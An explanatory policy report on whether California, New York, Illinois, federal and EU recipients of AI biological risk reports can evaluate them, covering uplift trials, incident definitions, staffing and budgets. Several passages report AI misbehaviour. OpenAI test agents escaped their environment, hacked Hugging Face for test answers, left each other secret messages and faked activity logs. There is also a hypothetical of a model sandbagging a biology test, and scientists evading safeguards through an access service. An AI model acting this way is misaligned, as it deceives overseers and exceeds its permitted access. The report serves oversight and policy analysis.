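# Can the agencies that receive AI biological risk reports evaluate and act on them?

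## What are AI biological risk reports, and who receives them?

An AI biological risk report is a filing or briefing in which an AI developer tells a government about its model's potential to help someone cause biological harm. California began requiring some of these reports in January 2026, and New York and Illinois follow on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has placed related duties on developers since August 2025. The US Commerce Department instead works with developers by agreement. The recipients are two emergency-management agencies, an office inside a financial regulator, a federal model-testing center and a part of the European Commission.

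These laws usually place biology under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), which in turn falls under a broader category of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 is typical. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model could contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. An official who opens a filing on catastrophic risk may therefore find biological risks alongside cyberattacks and loss of control.

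### Why developers test for biological danger

Developers consider two kinds of misuser, novices and experts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes how a model could help each. It can help novices use existing techniques they aren't trained in by explaining them, troubleshooting and choosing the right software, even if it does nothing to advance biology. It might increase the worst harm experts could cause by helping them design something that would otherwise have been impractical. The Forum adds that testing is harder because a model that looks harmless alone may be more dangerous once it can operate specialized biological software.

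People disagree about how large the danger is. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, points out that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated biological design before anyone knows whether it works. Some people in the field play down what current AI can do in this area.

Testers most want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. They can measure this by giving the model to one group of volunteers, leaving a second group with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and comparing how both do on a safe stand-in task. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little. Similarly, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially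 similar form, from a source other than a large general-purpose model.

In red-teaming, testers try to draw dangerous help or behavior from a model, often by getting past its safeguards. Companies open some of this work to outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who can find a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, meaning a single method that generally defeats them. A successful jailbreak does not establish uplift, since the model's help may be wrong or useless. Safety also remains unproven when testers fail, because a better tester might have succeeded.

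Developers turn such results into decisions by using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to a response such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework that describes its thresholds, but it lets the companies choose them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, so two companies can both report that a model is below the threshold and mean different things by it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is a little more specific. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories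 must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and add safety margins in case testers failed to bring out everything a model can do.

Dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons, makes these reports harder to evaluate. A vaccine scientist and an attacker may type exactly the same question. Test scores cannot show which of them is asking, and a reader without training in the field may struggle to tell whether the answer was dangerous.

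### Four kinds of report

People use the word "report" for four different things, and each reaches government, if it does, by its own path.

Pre-release test results describe what a model could do when its developer examined it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The company posts the summary on its website and need not file it with the state. New York requires an identical document, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Illinois has nearly the same rule. In Europe, signatories of the Code send an equivalent document, a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards, to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is optional, but a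 developer that declines must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Sharing test results with the US Commerce Department is voluntary.

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to submit periodic risk summaries, whether or not anything has happened. The summaries are confidential and cover only catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use of its models, not, for example, a member of the public misusing a chatbot.

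The three states require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to file an incident report after a critical safety incident. Under the California and Illinois definitions, an incident involving a biological weapon counts only if harm has already occurred. According to the California committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm." One category, in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, requires no injury. The EU also requires providers of the most capable models to file serious incident reports.

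The last kind is a tip from a developer about a suspicious user, such as one who keeps trying to get dangerous help from its model. The user may never hurt anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that working scientists had got around safeguards on its models, but it did not assert that they intended harm. A case like that does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident in California or Illinois, because it involves no injury and no deceptive model. The company can therefore choose whether to tell the authorities, even though a tip is the only kind of report that could reach officials while an attack was still being prepared.

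### The recipients and their deadlines

In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES, has a web page titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that links to a portal for reporting critical safety incidents and submitting periodic summaries of risk from internal use of AI models. Members of the public can also use the portal.

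Under its RAISE Act, New York has created an office to receive these reports, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and has already opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

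Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, incident reports go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to its attorney general. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties, including those for published frameworks and independent audits, begin a year later.

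In 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set federal reporting requirements for AI models above a computing threshold. Illinois later adopted the same threshold, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with any broad regulatory authority over AI. Developers therefore now share information by agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office.

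| Recipient | Type of filing | Deadline | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES (California) | Critical safety incident report | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
| | Internal-use risk summary | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Yes |
| DIGIT (New York) | Critical safety incident report | 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| | Summary of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or another schedule that the office accepts | Yes, from January 2027 |
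| Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (Illinois) | Critical safety incident report, also to the attorney general | 72 hours | Yes, under a law in force from January 2027 |
| | Summary of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Yes, under the same law |
| Commerce Department (CAISI) | Test results and briefings | None in statute | No |
| EU AI Office | Model Report | Before release | Only for signatories of the optional Code |
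| | Serious incident report | Depends on severity; 2 days where critical infrastructure is affected | Yes |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a 24-hour deadline overrides the usual state deadlines. Within that time, the developer must give a first warning to an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency instead of the recipient in the table.

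### From filing to response

A report can protect people only if someone receives it, reads it, evaluates it, refers it to an agency that can help, and acts on it or makes sure someone else does. As a hypothetical example, if each of these five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of reports would make it through all five.

An agency receives a report only if the developer notices an event, decides that it fits the legal definition, and files. The filing deadlines also start running at different times. California's runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Illinois uses the same test.

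SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit and allows it to review those from the public. The law has no similar provision for the periodic summaries, so an official could leave one unread without breaching the duty to review incident reports.

Judging a report means deciding whether the danger is real, how large it is and how quickly someone must respond. The incident forms in all three states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of its model. A biologist could not estimate uplift from these items alone, so a recipient that wants an estimate must know what else to request.

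All three states let officials decide whether to refer reports. New York's office may pass on both periodic summaries and incident reports, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Illinois officials may pass on only incident reports. Officials who choose to refer reports also need a safe way to send confidential material. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states borrow a platform that financial regulators already use.

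An agency might act on a report by calling the developer, commissioning new tests, warning hospitals or opening a criminal investigation. California's legislators clearly had responses like these in mind when they wrote in SB 53 that incident reporting lets government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge.

The steps don't always have to come in this order. An office with no biologists could forward every report to an agency that employs some and let them evaluate it. Such referrals would help address the first of two concerns about the arrangement, which is that recipients lack biological expertise. Emergency managers and financial regulators specialize in other fields. If they can neither assess a claim of uplift nor recognize which reports need a specialist's attention, they may overlook a serious warning among routine ones. Reliable referral would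 reduce this problem considerably, provided the specialists exist and have time to read what they receive.

The other worry is that reports will create a record of accountability without prompting officials to act. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's attorney general can seek penalties when a developer fails to publish or report what it must, makes false statements, or departs from its own framework. A company that accurately reports a grave danger and keeps to its framework has done what the law requires. Outsiders will see little of what officials do next, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. The states will instead publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. After a disaster, the records might show that the company warned the government in time and nobody responded. Hiring biologists would not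 fix this if they had neither the authority to intervene nor a way to reach someone who did.

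## What does it take to judge one?

No single expert can judge every AI biological risk report. A virologist may know whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory but misread the statistics of the trial that tested it. Officials need expertise outside both virology and statistics to find out who a suspicious user works for.

### The skills a reader needs

Laboratory experience helps a reader spot instructions that sound fluent but would fail in the lab. The reader's field also matters. Of the five biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), three involved viruses and two mainly involved toxins or venoms. An office with a virologist but no toxicologist would have struggled to judge the last two.

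Recipients also need someone who understands how to design AI evaluations and analyze the results, because developers sometimes claim more than their data can support. The AI developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous laboratory project with help from either its own model, Beam, or another company's model, Kimi K3. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and that the data contained a significant outlier, but it still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The lack of a significant difference between the models does not establish this, because the result would have been the same if both had helped people a great deal and by about the same amount. Low scores with both models might support the company's conclusion, but the evidence would still be weak because the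 sample was small.

Larger studies raise questions about who takes part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) invited more than 7,000 people to help test an unreleased model and ended up with 527 usable "red teams" across the four CBRN fields. It recruited through professors, university mailing lists and social media. A reader would want to know whether people who answer such invitations resemble the people a government worries about.

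Developers often report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these tasks no longer reveal much about new models. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk. Someone who didn't know which tasks were still informative could see two models with similar overall scores and miss that one had become more dangerous.

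People who have studied past weapons programs know that the scientists in one may not realize it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet program whose ultimate aim was to produce biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist's sincere account of a project therefore doesn't establish its purpose, and neither does a chatbot conversation with no mention of harm.

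Access to intelligence lets someone evaluating a report check a user's name or employer against what a government already knows, including ties that an institution doesn't make public. Much of that material is classified, so officials generally need a security clearance to see it and a secure place to discuss it. A virologist without a clearance may have to assess a suspicious project without the most important facts about it.

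### One trial, read by a generalist and by specialists

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory, which the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

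| Outcome | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure, chosen in advance) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed one core task, growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task (calculated afterwards) | | | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

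A generalist who looked at the main measure would probably conclude that AI did not help, and might suspect that it got in the way. The P value for that measure was 0.759, which means only that a result at least this favorable to AI would be common if AI had no effect. An untrained reader could easily mistake it for a 76% probability that AI makes no difference.

A statistician would notice that only nine people finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead, at 7.8%. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial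 had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The other results slightly favor AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, its lead in growing cells was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That is weak evidence on its own, because comparing several tasks in more than one way makes a significant difference more likely to appear by chance. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand. Together, the results suggest that AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory and probably did not triple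 their chances of success, though the models may not have helped at all.

A laboratory biologist would want to know why so many people failed. On one of the core tasks, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. From those numbers, the novices appeared to know what to do but lack the manual skill to do it.

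In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and reached a different conclusion. They found that only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, about double the 21% that the original count implied. The true rate for hands-on work could be lower, because nobody knows how the people who started with a faulty approach would have done with a sound one. Still, much of the trouble seems to have begun with bad advice from the models. That makes the trial less reassuring, since a developer can fix a model's mistakes in the next version. A recipient could reach this conclusion only by obtaining the notebooks and transcripts and finding someone who could understand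 them.

Even a clear measurement of uplift doesn't show how much danger it adds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That figure is a judgment, and other experts might choose a different one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* also says that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear threshold for officials to watch.

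### Why an older model's result says little about a current one

The Active Site trial found no clear effect on its main measure. A developer could truthfully cite that result in a report filed today, but the participants used models that are now more than a year old, and several things have changed since.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors in the transcripts and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. Anthropic's tests clearly placed its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, which trial participants could use, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

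SecureBio combines several benchmarks into a single index, which has risen across successive generations of models. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or beat human experts on tasks that require both biology and software skills.

People may also get better at using the models, which would increase uplift even if the models stayed the same. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate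 the answers.

None of this proves that a current model would help a novice succeed in a laboratory. AI was already beating virologists on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, yet it made little difference in the laboratory in a trial a few months later. Zhang's result doesn't contradict the trial's, since it concerns work on a screen rather than work by hand. Finding out whether newer models would help in the laboratory would take a new trial.

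Such trials are slow. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026) that it took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use in between. Righetti also thinks the 2025 result remains useful as a baseline, because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI.

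For the foreseeable future, recipients will often get reports on a new model whose best laboratory evidence comes from tests of an older one. They need to ask which version the developer tested, when, who took part, and whether the filters were on. They also need someone who can judge how far the results apply to the new model.

### Five cases without proof of intent

Judging a tip about suspicious users requires working out what those particular people are doing and why, whereas a trial can show what a model makes possible.

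The research in Anthropic's five cases was dual-use, meaning it could have supported the development of biological weapons but also had legitimate uses. One project's stated aim was to turn venoms into painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because it could not establish that the scientists meant any harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

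The first case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more harmful, and planned to do so at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a service that gave researchers access to its models from countries where Anthropic does not offer them. In May 2026 it banned the accounts and told government authorities and other affected AI companies what it had learned. The service's operator was back within days, and Anthropic later saw signs that the virus research was continuing.

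Anthropic's account of the case names no agency and describes no official response. The authorities may have responded privately, for example by raising the case with another government or starting to watch the institute. But if they hoped to act before the operator returned, they had only days to understand a complicated file.

They may also have many such files to sort. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. If four developers each sent a list of that length, an office would have about 140 projects to examine, most of them harmless. A reader without a scientific background would be tempted to forward everything or stop looking closely.

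Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who cautioned that nobody could tell from the cases whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons program. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement proves little, because the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. The scientists had hidden their identities or locations, which Koblentz said they might have done to keep a weapons project secret or simply to get the best available tools for their research and careers.

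Other experts were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's biological defense programs under Obama, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

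Koblentz's caution fits the published facts better, since even Anthropic does not go as far as Weber. But Koblentz and Weber may disagree more about what the cases prove than about what to do. Weber wants AI companies to deny their most capable biological tools to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because, in Weber's view, those countries continue to develop biological weapons. That policy doesn't depend on knowing whether a particular laboratory is part of a weapons program. Anthropic likewise banned accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use its models, regardless of what the account holders intended. A government would need much stronger evidence to accuse an institute publicly or impose sanctions on it. Recipients therefore have to know which decision a tip is meant to inform before they can judge whether it contains enough evidence.

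### What only a government could add

To judge whether research belonged to a weapons program, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publication record and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active program.

Anyone who knows the researcher's name can find much of this. Journals list a scientist's publications, institutions describe their partners, and many funders announce their grants. The developer may know more, because users reveal things in conversation. Anthropic learned this way that one of the toxin projects belonged to a state-supported research program. But a user may have registered under a false name. If the company can't identify the person, police or intelligence agencies might be able to, by using legal powers or asking a foreign partner.

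Governments have a larger advantage over outside scholars when an institution has something to hide. A scholar can read a laboratory's website but is unlikely to see a classified budget or a confidential agreement with a defense ministry. Evidence of an active weapons program is even harder to find. Some official conclusions are public, and Anthropic drew on international compliance assessments in one of its toxin cases. But governments rarely release the evidence behind such conclusions, which may come from intercepted messages, satellite images or informants. Insiders can also reveal what an institution hides. Ken Alibek, the first deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned the true purpose of their work only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

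Companies also hold evidence that governments lack. Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly be able to see, from how people use their models, threats that even governments cannot. In one of the five cases, a researcher drafted progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of the biological agents vague. An intelligence agency might have spent a long time trying to obtain those drafts. Judging a report therefore requires someone to compare the company's records with the government's.

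### A test of competence

Four questions can establish whether a recipient is able to judge what it receives:

1. Can it get a scientist from the right field to say whether the model's help would have worked?
2. Can someone read an uplift trial well enough to see that nine successes settle very little, and then obtain the underlying records from the developer?
3. Can an official with a clearance check the people and institutions in a tip against intelligence about weapons programs?
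4. Can it do these things in days when a case is urgent?

The first two questions matter most for test results and risk summaries, and the third is essential for a tip about a suspicious user. All four could apply to an incident report. A recipient passes if it employs the experts it needs, or if it already has an arrangement with outside experts and permission to show them the report. An office that would have to start looking for a virologist after the report arrived would not pass.

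## Can the state offices in California, New York and Illinois evaluate what they receive?

California probably can't judge a difficult biological report with its own staff. In early 2026 the governor proposed two posts at Cal OES to handle developers' filings on every kind of catastrophic AI risk. The only AI specialists the agency is known to have requested were for cybersecurity work. New York and Illinois won't receive mandatory reports until January 2027, so neither has a record to assess. All three offices may receive few biological reports anyway, because the state laws don't cover most of the dangers a developer could discover before anyone is harmed.

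### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in its analysis of the final bill. None of the four would cover the result if a developer repeated the Active Site trial with a new, unreleased model and found that the model made novices five times as likely to complete the core laboratory tasks.

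| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Does the trial result count? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury | No |
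| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the model deceived the developer |

The developer therefore appears to have no duty to report the result to Cal OES as an incident. A large developer's published risk summary might mention the finding, but the company may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and would have good reason to remove details about biological weapons. The company must keep the full text for five years, but the law's section on incident reporting gives Cal OES no power to ask for it. If the developer never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish the summary, and the finding would reach the state only if it affected the company's assessment of risks from internal use.

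A biology test could produce a reportable incident in the unusual case where a model deliberately answers badly to hide what it can do. The exception for tests meant to elicit deception might not apply, because the developer was trying to measure biological ability. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Cal OES would then need someone who understood both the model's behavior and the biology it had concealed.

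Even a real attack might not count as a reportable incident if it harmed few people. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, appear to read catastrophic harm as starting at the law's casualty threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. On that reading, a developer that learned its model had helped someone poison 20 people might have no incident to report. The law's wording is open to dispute, since a catastrophic risk can materialize and, by luck, cause less than catastrophic harm.

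Cal OES has already had to say publicly whether an incident required a report. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

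Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the answer was less clear. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk, because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. In August, after Snow testified, the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger, but it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk rose. A worrying result from a biology trial, with no deception and no victim, is far less likely to count.

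The deadlines have a similar gap. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but it might discover a biological attack late. Doctors would first have to recognize the outbreak as deliberate, and someone would have to connect it with a user's conversations. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a company might not know all the facts within the 15 days. The law allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

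SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company discovers that a user is about to release a pathogen but nobody has yet fallen ill, there is probably no such incident, so the deadline doesn't apply. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but SB 53 doesn't appear to require it.

### What Cal OES has to do with a filing

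Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the reporting section of SB 53, as enacted, doesn't define a review or set a deadline for one. An official who read the short form and did nothing more would arguably have complied. The section also doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand the records behind an uplift trial.

Cal OES must restrict access to the internal-use risk summaries to people with a specific need to know, but it has no stated duty to read them. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so scientists, journalists and rival companies could have checked them. In September lawmakers replaced publication with confidential summaries, which left state officials as the main outside readers, but did not add a duty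 to review the summaries. Cal OES may well read every one, but outsiders could not tell if it stopped.

Cal OES or the attorney general may refer an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies." Before sending one, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Public safety could be a reason to share a biological report or to withhold it. The list of recipients doesn't include county health departments or hospitals, where the first patients would probably appear.

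The permission to refer covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention the risk summaries. An official who found something alarming in a summary would have no express authority to show it to the state's own public health department, though the official might argue that a virologist there had a need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that bears on national security.

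Under SB 53, employees can report some biological dangers that their companies don't have to. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, but nobody has to have been harmed yet. A scientist who saw the fivefold result in the hypothetical trial could therefore report it even though the company need not. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection in September 2025, so it wouldn't cover an outside biologist hired to red-team the company's model. An employee's warning to the state would go to the attorney general's office, which would have to decide whether to involve Cal OES or anyone else.

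Cal OES could eventually receive fewer reports. The law lets it designate a federal incident reporting rule as a substitute if that rule is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal rule, even if that meant sending nothing to California.

### Why the reports go to an emergency agency

Before lawmakers settled on Cal OES, the July 2025 version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who heads the state's Department of Justice. The department told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations that it would need eight people in its Consumer Protection Section, at a cost of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. They would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The estimate also included outside consultants, who might have brought scientific knowledge, but the department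 did not ask for a scientist of its own.

Amendments on September 5 moved the reports to Cal OES, about a week before the legislative session ended. A floor analysis for the California Legislature (2025) estimated that receiving the summaries, reviewing incident reports and writing an annual report might cost the agency in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many people it needed. Setting up the reporting system could cost more.

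The governor then asked for much less. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for a March hearing lists the request as two posts and $618,000 a year at Cal OES from 2026–27. That is $309,000 a post, so some of the money may be for software or contractors. By comparison, the same budget proposed three posts and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. The administration said the $618,000 would pay for the two reporting channels, one for incidents and one for risk summaries, and didn't mention evaluating what came through them.

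California still proposed eight posts and $2.2 million to implement SB 53 at the Department of Justice, which enforces the law but no longer receives developers' incident reports. That was four times as many posts as it proposed for the agency that receives the filings. Some of the eight staff will handle whistleblower reports, so the split is somewhat less uneven than it looks.

According to the administration, an earlier cost analysis left out Cal OES because the September amendments came so late. The subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both proposals open, so the final budget may have given either office more or less. But even doubling the request for Cal OES would leave four people to cover cyberattacks, loss of control and all four CBRN fields.

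Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author on the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies responsible for it and the resources they received. Two staff positions would be plenty for an office that logged a few reports a year, but too few for one that had to evaluate a disputed uplift trial while a suspicious user was still active.

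Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject. Michael Chen worked on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about how to carry out laws like SB 53, while at the University of Oxford, and has since moved to the agency. Among other questions, the report considers how officials should triage information about AI incidents, which is very close to what the agency now has to do. It doesn't give Chen's job at Cal OES. Someone with that background could probably recognize a weak safety claim and know which questions to ask a developer, but judging whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory takes different training.

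### What the agency knows about

Cal OES handles SB 53 reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). It also uses the reporting portal's web page to offer public bodies free membership in a network for sharing information about cyber threats.

It makes sense to put the portal in a cybersecurity center, which should know how to protect the summaries. They may describe weaknesses in a company's most advanced models, and the business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to steal them. But a cybersecurity center has much less reason to employ anyone who can assess the biology in the summaries.

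Cal OES appears to have had no AI specialists to spare when SB 53 passed. A separate law, AB 979, requires Cal-CSIC to write a playbook by January 1, 2027, on how AI and cybersecurity specialists should share information about threats. In August 2025 the agency estimated that it would need two temporary staff with "the technical AI expertise to develop the playbook," according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025). The March budget proposal included both posts, at $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second. These specialists may be able to help colleagues read an AI company's report, but they are assigned to cyber defense and their funding is temporary.

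Cal OES also does little planning for biological disasters. The Assembly Committee on Emergency Management (2026) found in March that the agency had four catastrophe plans: one for floods in Northern California and three for earthquakes, one of which also covers tsunamis. It had no plan for pandemics and none for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents. Cal OES and federal agencies had recommended both plans in a 2008 planning document. AB 2472, the bill before the committee, would require both, along with a wildfire plan, but no fiscal committee had considered it by then. A narrower bill from 2025, which included a wildfire plan, had stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee.

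California would have some idea what to do even without the missing plans. It has a general emergency plan, under which 18 groups of agencies and other organizations handle different parts of a response, and it went through COVID-19 without a catastrophic plan for pandemics. Cal OES trains for the scenarios in its catastrophic plans and updates those plans with federal officials every five years. It would probably be better prepared to act on a biological warning if it had practiced for one in the same way. A plan would be less helpful for deciding whether the warning was correct.

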